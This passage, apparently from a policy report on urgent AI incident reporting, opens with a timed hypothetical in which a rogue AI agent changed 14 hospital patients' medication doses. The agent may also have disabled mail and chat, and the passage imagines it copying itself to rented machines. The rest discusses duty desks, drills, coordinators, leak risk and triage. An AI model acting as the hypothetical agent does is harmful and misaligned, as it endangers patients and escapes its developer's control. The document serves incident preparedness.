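| 2:05 | She rings the hospital's switchboard and asks for the IT manager on call. The incident manager rings the national duty desk. |
| 2:07 | The national duty officer repeats the main facts and gives his name. The hospital's IT manager hasn't answered. |
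| 2:08 | The incident manager sends the signed notice to the duty desk and the hospital from a spare laptop with a mobile connection. |
| 2:10 | The engineer gives up on the IT manager for now and asks the switchboard for the senior nurse on duty. The national duty officer rings the developer back on the number in his directory to make sure that the warning is genuine. |
| 2:13 | The nurse repeats the instruction to check doses against printed charts, gives her name and starts calling the wards. |
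| 2:20 | The IT manager answers a call from the duty officer and disconnects the medication server. |
| 2:30 | The engineer rings the nurse with update 204.2, which lists 14 patients whose doses the agent changed. |

The warning took 13 minutes from the alarm, and eight minutes from the engineer's first call to the hospital, to reach somebody who could protect the patients. The engineer saved time by asking for a nurse. The nurse could make the patients safer without touching a computer, even though an IT manager is the natural person to call about an intruder. A hospital's directory entry should therefore include somebody on the wards.

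The engineer didn't need to know whether the agent had disabled mail and chat or they had failed in an ordinary outage. If she had tried to find out first, or waited for the systems to come back, the delay could have lasted all night.

If the switchboard had been dead as well, the duty officer could have asked the police to send a car to the hospital. A car might take twenty minutes or more to get there, so a duty officer should ask for one as soon as the telephones fail and cancel it if somebody answers.

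A false alarm would have caused little disruption. The nurses would have spent about an hour checking charts, and the engineer could have sent a prepared cancellation under the same number. If the only safe response were to shut down the intensive care unit's equipment, the nurse would be right to want confirmation from the duty officer before she acted.

Other details of the example also made the incident easier for the developer to handle. The agent ran on the developer's own computers, so one command stopped it, and the logs immediately showed who the victim was. If the agent had copied itself to rented machines elsewhere, the incident manager would also have had to call the companies that own them. Without recent printed charts, the hospital would have had no safe list of doses to check against.

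### Drills

The developer can discover most of these problems in advance by rehearsing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends regular tabletop exercises, in which AI companies, computing providers and government agencies talk through an emergency together. These exercises are good for settling who is in charge, but organisations also need to make real calls at awkward hours, such as Saturday night, to check that somebody answers.

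In a useful drill, the organiser switches off mail and chat, gives the engineer a made-up incident and times how long it takes for a named person to repeat the facts. The organiser should tell the duty desks that a drill will take place that month, but not the date, and every message should begin and end with the word "exercise". Both steps are meant to avoid the kind of confusion that set off Hawaii's false missile alert.

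Publishing the response times would let outsiders compare intake points, which current comparisons don't do by speed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores countries on six criteria for incident reporting, such as whether an official channel exists and whether the authorities have published records of incidents they received or handled. Those records are better evidence of a working channel than an online form is. But a country could meet all six criteria even if staff checked its reporting portal only on weekdays.

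### Is the journey worth shortening?

Critics can fairly object that getting a message to its reader is often the shortest part of the delay. In the Medicare case, far more time passed before OpenAI sent its email than between the sending and the reading.

But better routes can also shorten those earlier delays. If outsiders can easily reach a developer, the developer may discover some incidents weeks earlier. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the cases. The share could be quite different for agents that attack strangers, because the study covered service faults and the people who reported them may have included the companies' own staff. Printed instructions that permit an incomplete notice also speed up the decision to send one.

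Delivery of the notice matters most when a developer detects an incident within minutes, as in the hospital example, and nobody knows how many future incidents will be detected that quickly. A developer that rarely looks at its agents' logs should probably pay for more frequent log review before it pays for a duty desk.

### One desk or many?

A developer, a regulator, a cyber security centre and a police force might each have an intake point, and a victim could waste half an hour choosing between them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a single government coordinator as a "clear landing spot" for people who don't know whom to tell. Companies could still contact other agencies directly.

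The same approach would work for urgent notices if each country had one public emergency number for AI incidents. Any other desk that received a notice would have to pass it on, and would stay responsible for it until the next desk acknowledged it. The warning would then not be lost if the caller contacted the wrong desk.

But a single coordinator is also a shared point of failure, so regular senders need direct numbers for the other desks. Choosing the coordinator may also be difficult, since the 2024 proposal considered several US agencies and found no obvious choice. An incident that crosses borders would still involve several national numbers.

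### More copies, more leaks

Each extra recipient could leak a flaw that attackers can use. Suppose every recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the details before the victim fixes the flaw. With three recipients the overall risk is about 3%, and with twenty it is about 18%. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists fear of leaks among the reasons developers don't report to government, and says that the coordinator should take only the information it needs to sort reports.

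The first message is minimal. Everyone on the list learns who is in danger and what to do, but only the people who have to repair the system get the technical details, over an encrypted path. Poor channels can also cause leaks, because researchers who don't trust the official route may publish their findings too early.

This works less well when the danger and the flaw are hard to separate. Telling a hospital to disconnect its medication server gives any attacker who sees the notice a strong hint about where to look. Sometimes the recipient also can't act without the details, such as when a company needs to know which login an agent stole. The sender then has to accept some risk of a leak, which is easier to justify when harm is already under way.

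### Who can afford a night desk?

A week has 168 hours. If each staff member covers about 35 of them after holidays and training, keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes about five people. A developer with twelve staff can't do that, and neither can a small regulator.

Twenty small developers could share one desk, each paying for a quarter of a post. A small regulator could have the national cyber security centre answer its urgent line at night. The person who takes the call needs a short form to fill in and a list of people to wake, but doesn't have to be an AI expert.

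The shared desk can't stop a developer's agent, so each company still needs somebody on call who can. In a company of twelve, three engineers might each be on call every third week. Some will forget or sleep through a call. Companies could let the desk suspend their agents when nobody answers within ten minutes. This would protect victims, but many companies would hate it, and anyone who fooled the desk could shut down a healthy service. A shared desk can also fail for all twenty companies at once.

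### Floods of weak notices

Making reporting easier will increase the number of weak reports. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that vague definitions would add to the problem, because companies would report too much to avoid liability and could overwhelm the people who read the reports.

Suppose a news story prompts thirty calls and messages within a few minutes, and one of them is about a real emergency. If the duty officer spends ten minutes on each in turn, the last one waits nearly five hours. If he first spends one minute on each, asking what is happening, who could be hurt and how soon, he can check all thirty in half an hour. With two colleagues on call to help, it would take ten minutes.

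Regular senders can also have codes that move their messages to the front of the queue, and software can group messages about the same event. Sidhu and colleagues recommend this grouping for a developer's internal alerts, as long as it never hides an alert in a high-severity category. The same condition should apply to messages from outside the company.

A one-minute check will still sometimes go wrong. Unregistered victims are the most likely to suffer, because they have no code, may not know the technical terms and may sound confused when something alarming is happening to them. A desk could reduce the risk by having a second person review the notices the first set aside, ideally within the hour. That takes more staff time, and an hour would be far too long for the patients in the hospital.
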